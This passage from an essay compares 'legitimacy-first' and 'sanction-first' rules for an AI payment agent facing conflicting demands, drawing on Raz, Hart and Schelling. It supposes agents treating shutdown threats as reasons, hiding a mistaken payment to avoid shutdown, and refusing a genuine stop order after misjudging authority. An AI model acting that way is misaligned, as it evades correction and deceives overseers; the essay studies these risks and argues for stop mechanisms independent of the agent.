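An order also replaces only the reasons that fall within the authority's scope. In the encyclopedia's example, a manager's instruction settles whether another task would be more efficient, but may not settle whether the work is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, the finance head can decide that a check matters more than speed, but if the hold were really meant to conceal a theft, that position would not entitle anyone to the agent's help.

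It is less obvious that an order rules out a threat as a reason for acting. Obligations typically exclude reasons of convenience and ordinary preference, but not every contrary reason. A clerk who pays the invoice to keep a job has a serious reason, and few people would blame the clerk much. An AI agent does not depend on a job for income, so the argument for leaving threats out of the decision is stronger for agents than for people.

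Raz's account may give experts too much authority. Stephen Darwall objected that a financial adviser could meet its conditions, because the client would do better by following the adviser's instructions, yet the client has no duty to obey. By the same reasoning, a consultant who understands payments better than the finance head has no right to direct the agent. Power does not create that right either. David Estlund imagined a dictator's child whose orders people have reason to follow because the government will respond with violence if they disobey. The sales head's threat might give an agent a similar reason to pay without giving the sales head any authority over payments.

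### What could punish a program

This comparison assumes that someone can penalise an AI agent. Gross and his colleagues defined a sanction by what it gives or takes away, so a threat is a sanction only if the agent expects to lose something that affects its choices.

The threat of shutdown may affect even an agent that has no wish to go on existing. An agent that has to pay 200 suppliers by Friday cannot finish if it is shut down on Thursday, so it may treat the threat of shutdown as a threat to its task. The threat of replacement need not have this effect, because another agent could take over the list and pay everyone on time.

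Retraining changes a model's later behaviour, which is a loss only to a model that wants to keep its present aims. Developers use training mostly to shape behaviour, not to punish. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's constitution plays a crucial role in its training, so training, which somebody might use as a threat, can also produce a model that threats do not influence.

Poor ratings could affect the agent's behavior even if it never thinks about them. Suppose sales staff give it a low rating whenever it holds a payment, finance staff rarely rate it at all, and the developer trains the next version to produce highly rated responses. The next version may pay more readily without expecting a penalty. It would behave much like a sanction-first agent even though nobody wrote that rule. Schelling observed that a series of small penalties can be more credible than one drastic one, and a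 bad rating for each held payment is such a series. To keep training from producing this behavior, the developer would have to check whether the people who gave the low ratings had a right to what they asked for.

Legal penalties do not fit software well either. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, notes that the law places duties on persons, which AI agents are not, so it is unclear how an agent could break the law. He compares telling AI systems to follow the law to telling cows to follow it. If the company's agent pays wages late, the company is fined.

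### Harm to other people

A fine on the company, like any other harm to someone else, is not a sanction on the agent. An agent that strictly followed the sanction-first rule would ignore the fine unless someone also threatened the agent itself. It would give in to the sales head over a conference and do nothing about unpaid staff. This is a strong objection to the rule, and the rule's name tends to hide it because "consider the penalties" sounds like "consider the consequences".

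The legitimacy-first rule does not settle what to do about harm to others either. Suppose the £40,000 is for a clinic's medicines, and the supplier will not deliver until it is paid. The agent should tell the finance head at once. If nobody answers and patients are in danger, the finance head's right to delay payments may not extend to this case. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for designing agents to obey human laws, which would limit what even a rightful requester can ask.

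A simple way to separate the two is to ignore any harm to the agent itself. The sales head's argument then fails if it is only that the company will replace the agent, but it still holds if patients will go without medicine.

However, a requester can also threaten harm to others. The sales head might say, "If you hold this payment, I will take my best customers to a competitor." The test above accepts this argument because the company would suffer, but the threat is still extortion. The agent can use Schelling's distinction and ask whether the harm follows from holding the payment or from the sales head's decision to punish it. If a supplier stops deliveries until it has been paid, that harm follows from holding the payment, whereas the loss of customers would follow from the sales head's decision. Giving in to threats against other people teaches requesters to make them, just as giving in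 to threats against the agent does. If the threatened harm is severe enough, refusing may still be worse than giving in, and the agent should bring in a person with the authority to decide.

### Ties, signals and correction

The legitimacy-first rule is of little use if the conflicting demands are usually equally legitimate. Most of Murton's college presidents thought both sides had a right to their demands, and two heads of department will often both have some claim. An agent that referred every such dispute to the chief executive would soon become a nuisance. Yang and colleagues argue that a shared agent needs an explicit rule for settling conflicts, and that without one a model may favour assertive wording or the roles it encounters most often.

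Hart's work suggests where such a rule could come from. He distinguished rules that impose duties from rules that give people the power to create, change or remove duties. "Hold this payment" imposes a duty on the agent only because a rule of the second kind gives the finance head that power. The company can reduce ties by making these powers more precise. For example, the finance head might be able to delay a refund for two working days, after which the sales head decides. The chief executive would then hear only disputes that nobody foresaw.

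People outside the company are a separate case. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* describes agents that negotiate with vendors or screen messages on a person's behalf, and counterparties who may use pressure, flattery or invented urgency to win concessions that the person never authorised. The events firm may have a right to its £40,000, but that is a claim against the company and does not entitle the firm to tell the company's agent when to pay. The paper also criticises tests of helpfulness that count helping the other party as success, because such tests would reward an agent for giving in to the firm.

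A better argument for considering penalties is that they can indicate who has authority. Power and rights tend to go together in organisations, so someone who can have the agent replaced may well be entitled to direct it. Suppose 30 per cent of the people who ask for a certain kind of payment have authority over it. If 40 per cent of those with authority make threats, and only 20 per cent of those without it do, a threat raises the chance that the person has authority from 30 to 46 per cent. But once people learn that threats help, those without authority have a reason to make more of them. If they threaten as often as those with authority, a threat leaves the chance at 30 per cent.

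A threat may also be a sign that the matter is urgent, since the sales head presumably would not risk a quarrel over a trivial invoice. The agent can use this information without giving in by asking what will happen if the payment waits until tomorrow and passing the answer to the finance head, who may then make the phone call sooner.

The most serious worry about the legitimacy-first rule is that an agent that ignores penalties may also ignore people who are trying to correct it. Anthropic's approach suggests a reply. Claude's first priority is not to undermine appropriate human oversight, which *Understanding Principals* links above all to Anthropic's ability to correct Claude "via appropriate and legitimate channels". Under this approach, the model accepts correction because of who is correcting it and how, so it doesn't need to fear the consequences of refusing. The payment agent stops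 if the finance head tells it to, but carries on if the sales head threatens to have it stopped.

A sanction-first agent may be no easier to correct. If shutdown is a penalty, the agent has a reason to avoid it, and hiding a mistaken payment may be easier than never making one. In Hart's example, a man who has bribed the police still has his duty, but a sanction-first agent has no reason to comply once it is confident of escaping punishment.

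The reply does not remove the worry entirely, because a legitimacy-first agent that has wrongly decided that the finance head is an impostor will refuse a genuine order to stop, and no penalty will change that decision. The company therefore needs a way to stop payments that does not depend on the agent's judgement, such as withdrawing its access to the bank account. Unlike a sanction, this works even if the prospect of it does not influence the agent's decisions.
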